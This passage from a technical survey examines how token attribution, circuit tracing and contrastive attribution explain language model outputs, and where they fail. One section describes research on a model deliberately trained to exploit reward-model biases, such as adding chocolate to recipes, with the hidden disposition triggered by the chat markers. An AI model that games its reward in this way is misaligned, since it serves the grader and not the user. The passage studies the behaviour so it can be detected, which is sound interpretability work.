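| Task | Accuracy without the example, rule A correct | Accuracy without the example, rule B correct | Removal, top-2 | Removal, top-1 |
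|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-Distinct | 98.0% | 0.5% | 58.2% | 56.0% |
| Tense-Article | 98.0% | 2.0% | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| Pos-Title | 68.5% | 31.5% | 59.0% | 51.1% |
| Add-or-Multiply | 34.5% | 65.5% | 93.1% | 92.2% |

In Linear-or-Distinct, when the examples did not determine the rule, the model almost always copied the letter in the fixed position. If that was the correct rule, the model gave the right answer with or without the decisive example, so removing the example had almost no effect and its attribution score was close to zero.

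This accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. Suppose removal always finds the decisive example when the default is wrong, and ranks the examples at random when the default is right. Each case makes up half of the questions, so with ten examples, top-1 accuracy would be $0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 55\%$ and top-2 accuracy would be 60%. The actual figures are 56.0% and 58.2%.

Add-or-Multiply and Pos-Title are harder to reconcile. The model's preference is about equally strong in both, yet removal succeeds in one and fails in the other. One possible reason is that accuracy counts answers, while removal measures probabilities. If the model splits its probability between the rules on every question, removing the decisive example always lowers the probability of the right answer. If the model puts nearly all its probability on one rule on every question, but its default rule varies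 with the words in the prompt, removing the example makes no measurable difference in half of the cases. Both patterns could produce a split of roughly two to one.

When removal gives the decisive example a score of zero, the score may be correct. The example settles the puzzle for a careful reader, but the model would have given the same answer without it. The benchmark counts the score as a failure, on the assumption that a model with the right answer must have inferred the rule from the decisive example. A faithful method could therefore do badly on half of the questions. Ye and colleagues could test this by reporting attribution accuracy only for questions in which the correct rule goes against the model's default.

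The same difficulty arises whenever the model can get the same information from another source. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, supplying several relevant passages with each question. The attribution methods it tested included *TracLLM* (2025), which searches long prompts for the texts behind an answer. With the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the passage TracLLM ranked first was enough by itself to recover 86% of the accuracy gained from the full set. Removing that passage from the full set lost only 25% of the gain, because the other passages contained much of the same information. Knowledge from training can also make up for a missing passage.

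### Swapping the evidence instead of removing it

We can get around the default by replacing the decisive example with one that supports the other rule. In Add-or-Multiply, that means changing "vvv → vvvvv" to "vvv → vvvvvv". Suppose a hypothetical model adds two by default, and gives "iii" a probability of 0.99 with the original prompt, 0.97 with the example removed and 0.02 with the example swapped. The removal score is $\ln(0.99/0.97) \approx 0.02$, and the swap score is $\ln(0.99/0.02) \approx 3.9$. The swap shows that the model's answer depends on which rule the example supports, even though the model would have added two without the example.

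Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, use this kind of comparison for rules and evidence supplied in a prompt. They changed only what the rule specified and measured how far the log-probability of the same response moved. They also recorded the resulting difference in the network's internal state and added it back while the model was reading the altered rule. On average over three models, this restored the original behaviour in 98% of cases. Adding a difference that carried no rule content restored it in 8%.

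Swapping works best for checking an example that someone already suspects. The analyst has to know the rival rule, and "aa → aaaa" has no equivalent swap because any other output would break both rules. Swapping therefore can't rank all ten examples.

### A more favourable result for integrated gradients

Datta, Wang and colleagues (2025) evaluate IG much more favorably in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*. They report that its scores reliably capture how much individual examples influence a prediction. Later examples generally score higher, which agrees with results from gradient-free methods.

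The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies use different standards. Datta and colleagues ask how much each example influenced the prediction, while Ye and colleagues ask whether the method picks out the one example that logically settles the rule. When a model's default is already right, a low score for the decisive example counts as a success by the first standard and a failure by the second. Datta and colleagues also find that IG works better with some prompt formats than others, so a good result with one format may not carry over to another.

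Their finding about position is harder to reconcile with the results of Liu and colleagues, who combined IG with one of their own scores and found that it gave far too much credit to the start of the text. The scores fell roughly exponentially along the prompt and obscured the word that mattered, "Columbia". They blame attention sinks and very large gradients near the zero baseline, where the input is unlike anything the model has seen. The discrepancy may come partly from a difference in the units being scored. The start-of-text marker, a common sink, belongs to no example, so a ranking of examples would exclude it.

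Ye and colleagues also found position effects. On Gemma-2-2B, IG did better at associative recall when the decisive example came near the end, while removal and the gradient norm did better on Verb-Object when it came near the beginning. Users can check for such effects by reordering the examples and rerunning the method. If the high score stays at the same position instead of moving with the example, it is weak evidence about the example's content. The bias may still come from the model rather than the method, since models do give more weight to some positions.

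### Finding one sentence in 10,000 tokens

Retrieval makes for a simpler test, because the model doesn't have to infer anything. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated text and asked for the password. They attributed the answer to the prompt and measured the share of the total score that fell on the relevant tokens:

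$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{score of system prompt, hidden sentence and question}}{\text{score of all tokens}}.$$

They tested six existing methods: the gradient norm, gradient × input, TokenSHAP (which estimates Shapley values), AtMan (which perturbs attention), TDD (which uses the model's distributions over tokens), and AT2 (which fits a linear model). The table gives the results for Mistral-7B. The last two columns divide each hit ratio by that of a method that gives every token the same score.

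| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Multiple of even split, 1,000 | Multiple of even split, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Gradient × input | 13.6% | 1.8% | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| TDD | 13.3% | 4.4% | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 2.8 | 7.8 |

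On 10,000-token prompts, every method assigned more than 94% of its score to text that had nothing to do with the answer. Much of that score went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods collapse on long prompts.

The hit ratio exaggerates the collapse because small scores on thousands of irrelevant tokens add up. Suppose 72 relevant tokens score 10 each and 9,928 irrelevant ones score 1 each. Every relevant token outranks every irrelevant one, but the hit ratio is only 6.8%. On Mistral-7B, the relevant tokens stood out more from the average as the prompt grew, for all six methods. This also helps explain why longer prompts did not hurt the gradient methods in Ye and colleagues' test, which measured only rankings.

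A pruning test by Zhang and colleagues supports this reading. They deleted the lowest-scored tokens from long question-answering prompts and had Qwen3-14B answer from the rest. With half of the tokens removed, accuracy was 79.6% when tokens were scored by gradient norm and 45.5% with a control that scored all tokens equally. The gradient norm's ranking clearly separated useful text from padding, even though it barely beats an even split on hit ratio.

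Some of the failures are still real. On Llama-2-7B with 4,000 tokens, gradient × input gave the relevant tokens a smaller share of the attribution than an even split would have. The hit ratio can also overstate a method's accuracy, because the question and the system prompt count as relevant, so a method can get credit without finding the password. For a heat map, the share matters as well as the ranking, since a user will struggle to spot one sentence in a long document that is faintly shaded all over. *TracLLM* reduces this problem by scoring 100-word passages and returning the top five.

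Zhang and colleagues propose a different remedy, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO). It gives each input token an adjustable boost $\alpha_i$ to the attention it receives and searches for the boosts that make the answer $y$ most likely, with a penalty that keeps most of them small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = -\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i).$$

Here $\sigma$ maps each boost to a number between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At 10,000 tokens, ABO's hit ratio on Mistral-7B was 15.4%, nearly three times the best of the other methods. But a token that would help if the model attended to it more isn't necessarily one that the model used. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 50 maths problems that a model had got wrong by misreading the question, and boosted the words it had overlooked, such as "remaining". The model then solved 45 of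 them. Boosting is useful for repairing such errors, but it works because the boosted words had too little influence the first time.

### When the model reasons before it answers

Zhang and colleagues also ran the password test on a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and got similar results. The task requires little reasoning, since the prompt ends with "Your answer is:" and the model only has to copy a word.

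In an additional experiment that comes closer to the problem, Ye and colleagues gave Add-or-Multiply to Gemma-2-27B-IT, a version of the model trained further after pre-training, and told it to work step by step. They then attributed the final answer and ranked the ten examples, but not the written reasoning.

| Method | Top-1 | Top-2 | Share of score on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 11.3% | 17.4% | 82.1% |
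| Gradient norm | 12.4% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| Gradient × input | 14.9% | 29.8% | 23.0% |
| IG | 8.9% | 22.7% | 42.9% |

Removal was the best method when the model answered without reasoning, but it did no better than guessing when the model wrote out its reasoning, probably because that reasoning already contained the rule. The gradient norm kept some of its advantage in top-2 accuracy. The last column depends heavily on how the analyst combines token scores. When Ye and colleagues used the highest token score in each part instead of the sum, IG's share on the reasoning fell from 42.9% to 7.5%. These results come from one task on one model, but they suggest that absorption can also keep attribution from finding the example from which a model inferred a rule.

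### Asking the model which example it used

Ye and colleagues also asked the models directly. This worked better on larger models, especially for Linear-or-Distinct and associative recall, and worse as the number of examples grew, which is the opposite of how the gradient methods behaved. However, their prompt gave the model the correct answer and asked which example was most helpful in reaching it. A capable model can work that out from the prompt without any access to how it arrived at its own answer, and a different model could do it equally well.

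*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It trains models to report which information they used, and checks the reports against the answers each model gives when that information is different or missing. A report can't pass just by sounding sensible. The default rule is a problem here too, because a model that would have added two letters anyway should, by this standard, leave "vvv → vvvvv" out of its report.

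## Why do token scores miss computation inside the network?

A token score connects the two ends of a calculation and leaves out the middle. In a transformer, the middle is large. The network keeps a vector for every position in the text, and each layer adds to that vector twice, first through attention and then through a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block that works on one position at a time. If $r^{(\ell)}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, then

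$$r^{(\ell)} = r^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)},$$

where $a^{(\ell)}$ comes from attention and $m^{(\ell)}$ from the MLP. For a prompt of ten tokens, a model with 32 layers computes 320 such vectors. Token attribution reduces them to ten numbers.

Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, each block's output can reach any later block directly. A token can therefore influence the answer along many parallel routes, which its score combines into one number. Suppose "Dallas" supports the answer "Austin" directly, with a weight of 0.3. It also supports an internal representation of Texas, with a weight of 0.8, which in turn supports "Austin" with a weight of 0.5. If effects multiply along a route and add across routes, the total is $0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. "Dallas" would get the same score in a model that had memorised "Dallas, Austin" as a pair and had only a direct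 route of weight 0.7.

### A step that isn't in the prompt

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looks for this hidden step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The word "Texas" isn't in the prompt, so no token score can refer to it.

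They built an internal attribution graph, which shows how concepts inside the network influence each other. To do this, they replaced the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates the blocks' output using 30 million features. These are units that are mostly inactive and often respond to something recognisable, such as a place. An error node supplies any difference between the transcoder's output and that of the original blocks. Attention weights stay fixed at their values on the prompt, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another easy to calculate. The researchers then pruned the graph and grouped related features by hand.

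In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". This graph describes a substitute model and is only a hypothesis about Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the features for naming a capital were largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

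The most telling test replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a version of the prompt that mentions Oakland instead of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento". Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt would also produce "Sacramento", but a model that had memorised both city-capital pairs would give the same answer. The internal swap leaves "Dallas" in the prompt, so it shows that the answer depends on which state the features represent.

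Haiku also has a shortcut, which appears in the graph as direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied.

### How well the Texas result has held up

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, found the same pattern in Gemma-2 2B. They report that the model activated "Texas" features before "Austin" features, and that it also used shortcuts.

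Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B without a transcoder. Automatic tracing left 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that match Anthropic's. Rescaling a group's activity changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing "Texas" again produced other state capitals. On most of 50 questions of this type, a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. These interventions are better evidence than the match with Anthropic's groups, because the researchers hand-picked fewer than a tenth of the neurons for having descriptions that made sense.

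Steering a group of features may not change the model's answer, even when the group's label suggests it should. ADAG, the automated tracing tool by Arora and colleagues, also sorted features for the Dallas question into groups. Steering a group labelled "state capital names" left the probability of "Austin" at 100%, while steering one labelled "Austin Dallas capital" cut it to 2.6%. The first label may be wrong, or other paths through the network may have compensated for the change.

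The Dallas prompt alone can't show how often models take the intermediate step. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a set of 100 similar prompts, half about US states and half about other countries. Each has a known intermediate answer, so researchers can count how often a tracing method finds the expected concept.

### What internal graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. Some of their checks are also weaker than they look, because their interventions hold features fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer agree with the graph. Changes in the model's answer are not guaranteed to agree with it.

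Error nodes, which nobody can interpret, are another gap. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares recent transcoders on 100 prompts, and the best has a replacement score of 0.617. This means that roughly 62% of the influence from prompt to answer runs through features alone, while nearly 40% still involves error nodes. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier circuits in which removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model. The replacement model may also divide the computation differently from the original. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, a test on GPT-2, supports the method but found hints of such a difference.

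According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the substitute behaves exactly like the original only on the prompt researchers built it for. With attention frozen, the graph can show that information came from a position but not why the model attended to that position. If a letter mentions "Dr Okafor" and later breaks off after "Dr", the graph can show that the model copied "Okafor", but not that attention went to the name because the name followed an earlier "Dr".

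Franco, Rohr and colleagues trace this missing part in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). For each attention head, they search for a small set of signals that the head needs in order to attend to a given token. They could describe 63% of the signals in GPT-2 well enough to pass a statistical test, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. In GPT-2, the signals also changed with the order of the names in otherwise similar sentences, so a graph for one wording may not hold for another.

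### Two cues that work together or replace each other

A single score per token doesn't show how tokens combine, and we can see this without looking inside the model. Suppose a rental contract has two clauses that each forbid subletting, and a model answers "no" when the tenant asks about it. A second contract allows subletting only if the landlord agrees and the rent is paid. Both conditions hold, and the model answers "yes". For each contract, let the target be 1 if the model gives the answer described and 0 if it doesn't.

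| Cues present | Either is enough (OR) | Both are needed (AND) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under OR, removing either clause alone changes nothing, so each gets a removal score of $1 - 1 = 0$, although together they determine the answer. Under AND, each gets $1 - 0 = 1$, and the two scores add up to 2, twice the effect of removing both clauses.

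Shapley values fix the totals by averaging each cue's contribution over both orders of adding the cues. Under OR, a cue contributes 1 if we add it first and 0 if we add it second. Under AND, these values are reversed. The average is 0.5 either way, so the scores add up to 1 but are identical for OR and AND, and the tenant can't tell from them whether striking out one clause would help. Integrated gradients (IG) also gives every cue 0.5 if we use a baseline of zero and the smooth versions $x_1x_2$ for AND and $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ for OR.

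To tell the two cases apart, we need a score for the pair:

$$f(A,B) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\varnothing).$$

This interaction is $+1$ for AND and $-1$ for OR. In the Dallas prompt, "capital" and "Dallas" work roughly like AND, while the route through Texas and the shortcut work more like OR. But a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs of tokens, and far more groups of three.

### Later layers can make up for a missing part

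Networks also contain backups that become active only when another part fails. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer often causes another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious cause of such backups.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for single attention heads in Pythia-1B, a small research model, on a million tokens of text. The experiment replaces a head's output with its output on other text and compares two changes:

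$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose an attention head directly adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, and its replacement adds nothing. If the logit falls by only 0.7, later parts of the network have made up the other 1.3. This effect, called self-repair, occurred for many heads in later layers, though it was imperfect.

*The Hydra Effect* also found that late MLP layers suppress the most likely token, and Lindsey and colleagues found late features in Haiku that work against "Austin" just when it is the likely answer. If support for "Austin" weakens, this suppression may weaken too, which would partly explain why the answer loses less than expected.

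These experiments disabled parts of the network rather than tokens in a prompt, but token-removal methods also measure the output after every later layer has responded to the change. A low removal score shows that the model can produce nearly the same output without a token, but the model may still have used the token when it was present. Relevance propagation traces the original run, so it can assign relevance to such a token, but its score then poorly predicts the effect of deleting the token.

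### Information that moves to another token

Given a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", Haiku ended the second line with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing those features and adding features for "green" affected the final word only when done at the line break. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

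Models can store a plan at a line break, which has no meaning of its own, and they also store information at full stops and other punctuation. Franco and colleagues traced information about "state" in Gemma-2 2B to the position of "containing" in the Dallas prompt. A position deep in the network therefore no longer represents the word that a user sees there.

How much this matters depends on the method. Attention weights from a late layer can highlight the line break and miss "grab it". Gradients with respect to the input embeddings capture the influence of "grab it", but may also give some credit to the line break, because its embedding helps create the place where the model stores the plan. Deleting the line break would remove that place, so the line break could get a high removal score. Most users would take a highlighted line break for noise. Some of the score on punctuation in the hidden-password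 test may also reflect real storage, but the test can't measure how much.

### Knowledge and dispositions in the weights

The Dallas prompt doesn't mention that Austin is the capital of Texas. The model learned this in training, and the knowledge is in its weights. Completeness nevertheless divides the whole change in output, $f(x) - f(x')$, among the tokens, so the score of "Dallas" includes whatever the model knows about Dallas. To measure the effect of training, we would have to compare two models on the same prompt:

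$$f_{\text{after}}(x) - f_{\text{before}}(x).$$

No token can take credit for this difference, because every token is the same in both runs.

This matters most when training has given a model a disposition its users don't know about. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". A token method might highlight "soup" and "ingredient", but anyone asking for a soup ingredient would use those words. The internal graph linked the answer to features for the reward-model biases and, more strongly, to a built-in connection between recipes and chocolate. When the researchers suppressed the bias features, the model answered "vegetables".

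One bias feature was active in all 100 short texts when they were laid out as a conversation between a human and an assistant, but in only one of them without that layout. The trigger seems to be the markers that show who is speaking, which analysts often drop from a ranking. Keeping them would help only a little, since a high score for a marker doesn't show what the marker triggers. In one test, suppressing the bias features cut the probability that the model would add an unrequested verse about its own poem from about 48% to 12%.

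The default rules that let models ignore a decisive example are also dispositions of this kind.

### Flat regions and second derivatives

A gradient can be zero even though a token matters, as with the function that rises to 1 and then stays flat. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) adds second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes. At the bottom of the curve $f = x^2$, the gradient is 0 but the second derivative is 2, which shows that moving in either direction would change the output.

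HETA gives token $i$ the score

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the attention-based influence that reaches the target. $S_i$ is the size of the second derivatives of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. The full matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is too big to compute, so HETA estimates $S_i$ from the Hessian's products with random vectors. $I_i$ is how much the model's next-token distribution changes when the token is masked. The default weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5. None of the three parts can be negative, so a token that made the answer less likely can score as high as one that supported it.

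Second derivatives don't fix the problem in the examples that Pramanik and colleagues use to motivate them. Their main example is $f = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at the point $(0,0)$. The gradient there is zero, although raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1. But the function is flat around $(0,0)$, so its second derivatives are zero too. Their smooth example is $\log(1 + e^z)$ for very negative $z$. Its first derivative is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and its second is $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$, which is always smaller. At $z = -5$ they are 0.00669 and 0.00665.

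The same happens when a model is almost certain of its answer. With two possible answers and $p = \sigma(z)$, the first derivative of $\log p$ is $1 - p$ and the second is $-p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.99$, these are 0.01 and −0.0099, both close to zero. Of HETA's components, only the masking term can still detect an influence in a flat region, because it makes a large change to the input, as any removal method does.

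HETA beat the other methods in most of the published tests, but its lead varies widely. On Llama-3.1 70B, it scored 9.9 on a test that perturbs the input according to the scores, and the next best method scored 1.55. In an ordinary deletion test on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, it scored 0.60 and the runner-up 0.59, a gap well within the variation between runs. A third measure takes the share of the score that falls on the evidence and subtracts the share that falls on an irrelevant passage. The result can't exceed 1, yet the values for HETA are between 4.25 and 5.10, so either the formula or the reported values must be wrong.

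The best evidence for HETA comes from a test that replaced internal states linked to each token and measured the effect on the answer. On GPT-J, HETA's ranking correlated at 0.78 with these effects, compared with 0.41 for gradients. In a related test, HETA's top five tokens included real evidence in 86% of cases. This fell to 77% without the second derivatives, 73% without the masking term and 70% without the attention term, so the second derivatives seem to contribute the least.

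The full method reportedly takes 1,280 seconds to process 1,000 prompts of 2,048 tokens with GPT-J on one graphics processor. Approximating the Hessian and splitting the text into overlapping windows cut this to 610 seconds, with almost no loss in the deletion test. These times are hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, which runs the model again for every masked token. At 1.28 seconds per prompt, each of the 2,048 runs could take only 0.6 milliseconds, which is far too short for a model of this size. The full method probably takes much longer than reported, unless the code uses a shortcut missing from the published algorithm.

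### When the mechanism doesn't matter

Asked about mechanism, Pramanik and colleagues reply that HETA attributes outputs to tokens and isn't meant to discover circuits. This is a fair reply, and it applies to most token methods. IG is designed to give the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function, however differently they work inside, so it can't discover circuits.

Token scores are enough for many purposes. A bank that wants to know whether an applicant's postcode affects a model's decision can change the postcode and measure the result. A developer looking for the passage behind a wrong date doesn't need to know which attention head processed it. Both questions are about the input, and the main risk is redundancy, where other parts of the input carry the same information. The bank can check for this by also changing other details that reveal where the applicant lives.

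Token scores aren't enough to predict what a model will do with untested inputs. Suppose one model finds the state first, while another has memorised the answers for large cities. Both answer "Austin", and "Dallas" gets the same score in each. Asked about a small town in Texas, the first model will probably be right if it can identify the town's state, while the second may have no memorised answer. A graph of each model's internal computation could reveal the difference, but testing both on twenty small towns would be easier. A hidden disposition is harder to find by testing, because we don't know which questions to ask.

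## Can attribution explain why a model chose one option over another?

When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant wants to know why the model chose "reject" over "approve". An ordinary attribution map for the word "reject" shows which text made that word more likely. That includes much of the prompt, such as an instruction to reply with "approve" or "reject", which makes both answers more likely without favouring either.

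### Subtracting the alternative

Contrastive attribution explains the difference between two options, which removes the credit they share. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) did this for text classifiers by keeping only the features that separate two labels. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applied the idea to language models. In the paper's example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Methods such as gradient × input usually give the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from". That word helps to explain why an "-ing" form comes next, but not why the model preferred "barking" to "crying".

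If the model chose A and the alternative is B, the target is

$$\Delta = z_A - z_B = \log p_A - \log p_B.$$

The difference between the logits of A and B equals the difference between their log-probabilities, because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels. Logits and log-probabilities therefore give the same contrastive scores. For gradient × input, integrated gradients (IG), removal and Shapley values, a token's contrastive score is its score for A minus its score for B. The numbers below are invented.

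| Token | Score for "barking" | Score for "crying" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "from" | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| "dog" | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| "stop" | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

The result depends on the alternative. The word "dog" might score much lower against "walking", which dogs also do. A contrast can also hide the influence of important words that favor both options. Suppose a medical model recommends an ambulance rather than a doctor's appointment. The words "chest pain" may have made both far more likely than rest at home, but if they raised both equally, their contrastive score is zero.

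When the options are longer than one token, the attribution target must be longer too. *GrAInS* (2025) applies integrated gradients to the difference in log-probability between two whole completions. The completions may differ in style and length as well as in the decision, and the attribution scores reflect all of these differences.

### Looking for the token where a response went wrong

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied contrastive attribution to mistakes that Qwen3 models made on four public benchmarks. They computed the scores with AttnLRP, a relevance propagation method.

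| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures | Clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Competition problems | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% |

A clean pair consists of the first wrong token and a better alternative. Four large language models each proposed the earliest point where the response went wrong, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two models agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, two or more models picked the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and came within three tokens of each other in 87% to 89%.

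For the alternative, Tan and colleagues used the most likely token in the model's top ten that corrected the response. If none did, they tried tokens suggested by a larger Qwen3 model, and if those failed too, they chose one by hand. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, meaning the model favored the wrong token by odds of at least 2.7 to 1.

This procedure excluded most failures. On IFEval and GAIA2, it excluded about two thirds because no suitable alternative led to a correct response. On EvalPlus, the annotators could not identify a first wrong token in 43% of failures. The results therefore describe only the minority of mistakes that depend on a single token. The number of cases behind some of the results is also unclear, since the rates imply 55 clean pairs for IFEval but an appendix refers to "all 21".

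### What the maps revealed

In most of the clean cases from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the input map alone showed a recognisable pattern. Many of the MATH cases stayed unexplained even after Tan and colleagues built internal attribution graphs. In one, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20. It wrote 1.4 and then added the digit 0, where the correct digit is 1. The input map can highlight the numbers in the problem, but the mistake lies in how the network calculated the power. The graphs tracked whole hidden states, which is probably too coarse to follow arithmetic.

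"Explained" here means that people saw a sensible pattern in the map. Two annotators working separately agreed on the outcome in 47% to 71% of cases. Agreement rose to 88% after they discussed the categories, but Tan and colleagues report that figure only for EvalPlus.

The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant word. One prompt asks for a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style, without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. Positive scores support the comma and negative scores support "and", so the word "commas" in the prompt should have a clearly negative score. It had one in Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B. A developer can use this score to distinguish a model that failed to apply an instruction from one that applied it but was influenced more by something else.

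Even in this simple case, the result depends on the attribution method. Plain gradients highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while AttnLRP gave more importance to "not allowed" and "commas". If "commas" had a large positive score, the ban may have made a comma more likely, and it would be wrong to say that the ban had "too little weight".

In other failures, the model put too much weight on an irrelevant token. In a coding task whose two inputs could come in either order, the model began a range with "(a" instead of "(min", and an earlier "(a" in the prompt had a high score on the map.

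In another IFEval case, the input map gave little help. The prompt asks for two names for a new tonic, in double angle brackets like "<<American Tonic>>", followed by the instruction "First repeat the request above word for word". Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First" instead of opening the first name with "<<". In the input map, the tokens "<<" and "brackets" counted against writing "First", and the token "First" counted strongly for it. The final logit difference was 5.25.

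The internal graph shows how support for each option changed across layers. At layer 16, the contribution of "<<" jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtook that of "First". "First" then added large contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23, while "<<" added them only at layers 22 and 24, and the model chose "First". This describes how "First" overtook "<<" but doesn't explain why "First" was a candidate. The model may simply have kept copying, since "First" is the next word in the prompt after the passage it was copying. Tan and colleagues could test this by starting that sentence of the prompt with a different word. If the model then wrote the new word, copying would explain the error better than any layer-by-layer account.

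### Flipping the choice

To check the scores, Tan and colleagues took 60 failures and masked the highest-scored input tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with an older relevance method, and 3.7 with plain gradients. The top-scored tokens clearly matter, but the new first choice may still be wrong. The published comparison also lacks a control that masks random tokens, which would show how easily these choices change whichever tokens are masked.

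They also tested how much the map depends on the chosen alternative. For each of 12 failures, they tried three other alternatives, and on average 7.5 of the ten strongest supporting tokens stayed the same.

When larger Qwen3 models read the IFEval failures, they usually preferred the better token, and the relevance scores on the instruction turned negative. Tan and colleagues see this as evidence that scaling corrects the mistakes for the right reasons. Part of the change is unavoidable, because the scores roughly add up to the difference they explain, so their total must fall when that difference falls. The shift on the instruction is better evidence than the fall in the total, which could have happened without it.

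### Choosing between two flights

Some market researchers use language models as stand-ins for customers. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) uses Shapley values to measure what such a model responds to. The study has since been extended to newer models. In its main example, Flight A costs 200 dollars and takes five hours, Flight B costs 350 dollars and takes two, and the model must answer with a single letter. Mohammadi attributes the log-odds of "A" over "B" to parts of the prompt, which makes the scores contrastive. He divides the prompt into 49 pieces, mostly single words, replaces absent words with underscores, and averages each piece's effect over 1,000 random orders of adding the pieces.

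For Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta, the two prices and two travel times received 11.2% of the credit in absolute value, compared with 8.2% under an equal split. The most influential piece was the "B." at the end of "Answer with a single letter, A or B." Naming "B" seems to make "B" a more likely reply, and contrast can't cancel this credit because the two options don't share the letter.

The models do take the flights into account. In the ten questions where one flight was better on one attribute and no worse on the other, all four models gave the better flight a probability above 0.9. The next table shows why the flights still get so little credit. The "alone" column shows the change when a piece is added to a prompt of underscores, and the "left out" column shows the drop when that piece is removed from the complete prompt.

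| Piece | Alone | Shapley value | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of A | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.88 |
| Travel time of A | 0.25 | −0.20 | −1.94 |
| Price of B | −0.25 | −0.03 | 1.50 |
| Travel time of B | 0.06 | −0.37 | −2.31 |
| "B." in the instruction | −4.94 | −1.30 | −2.00 |

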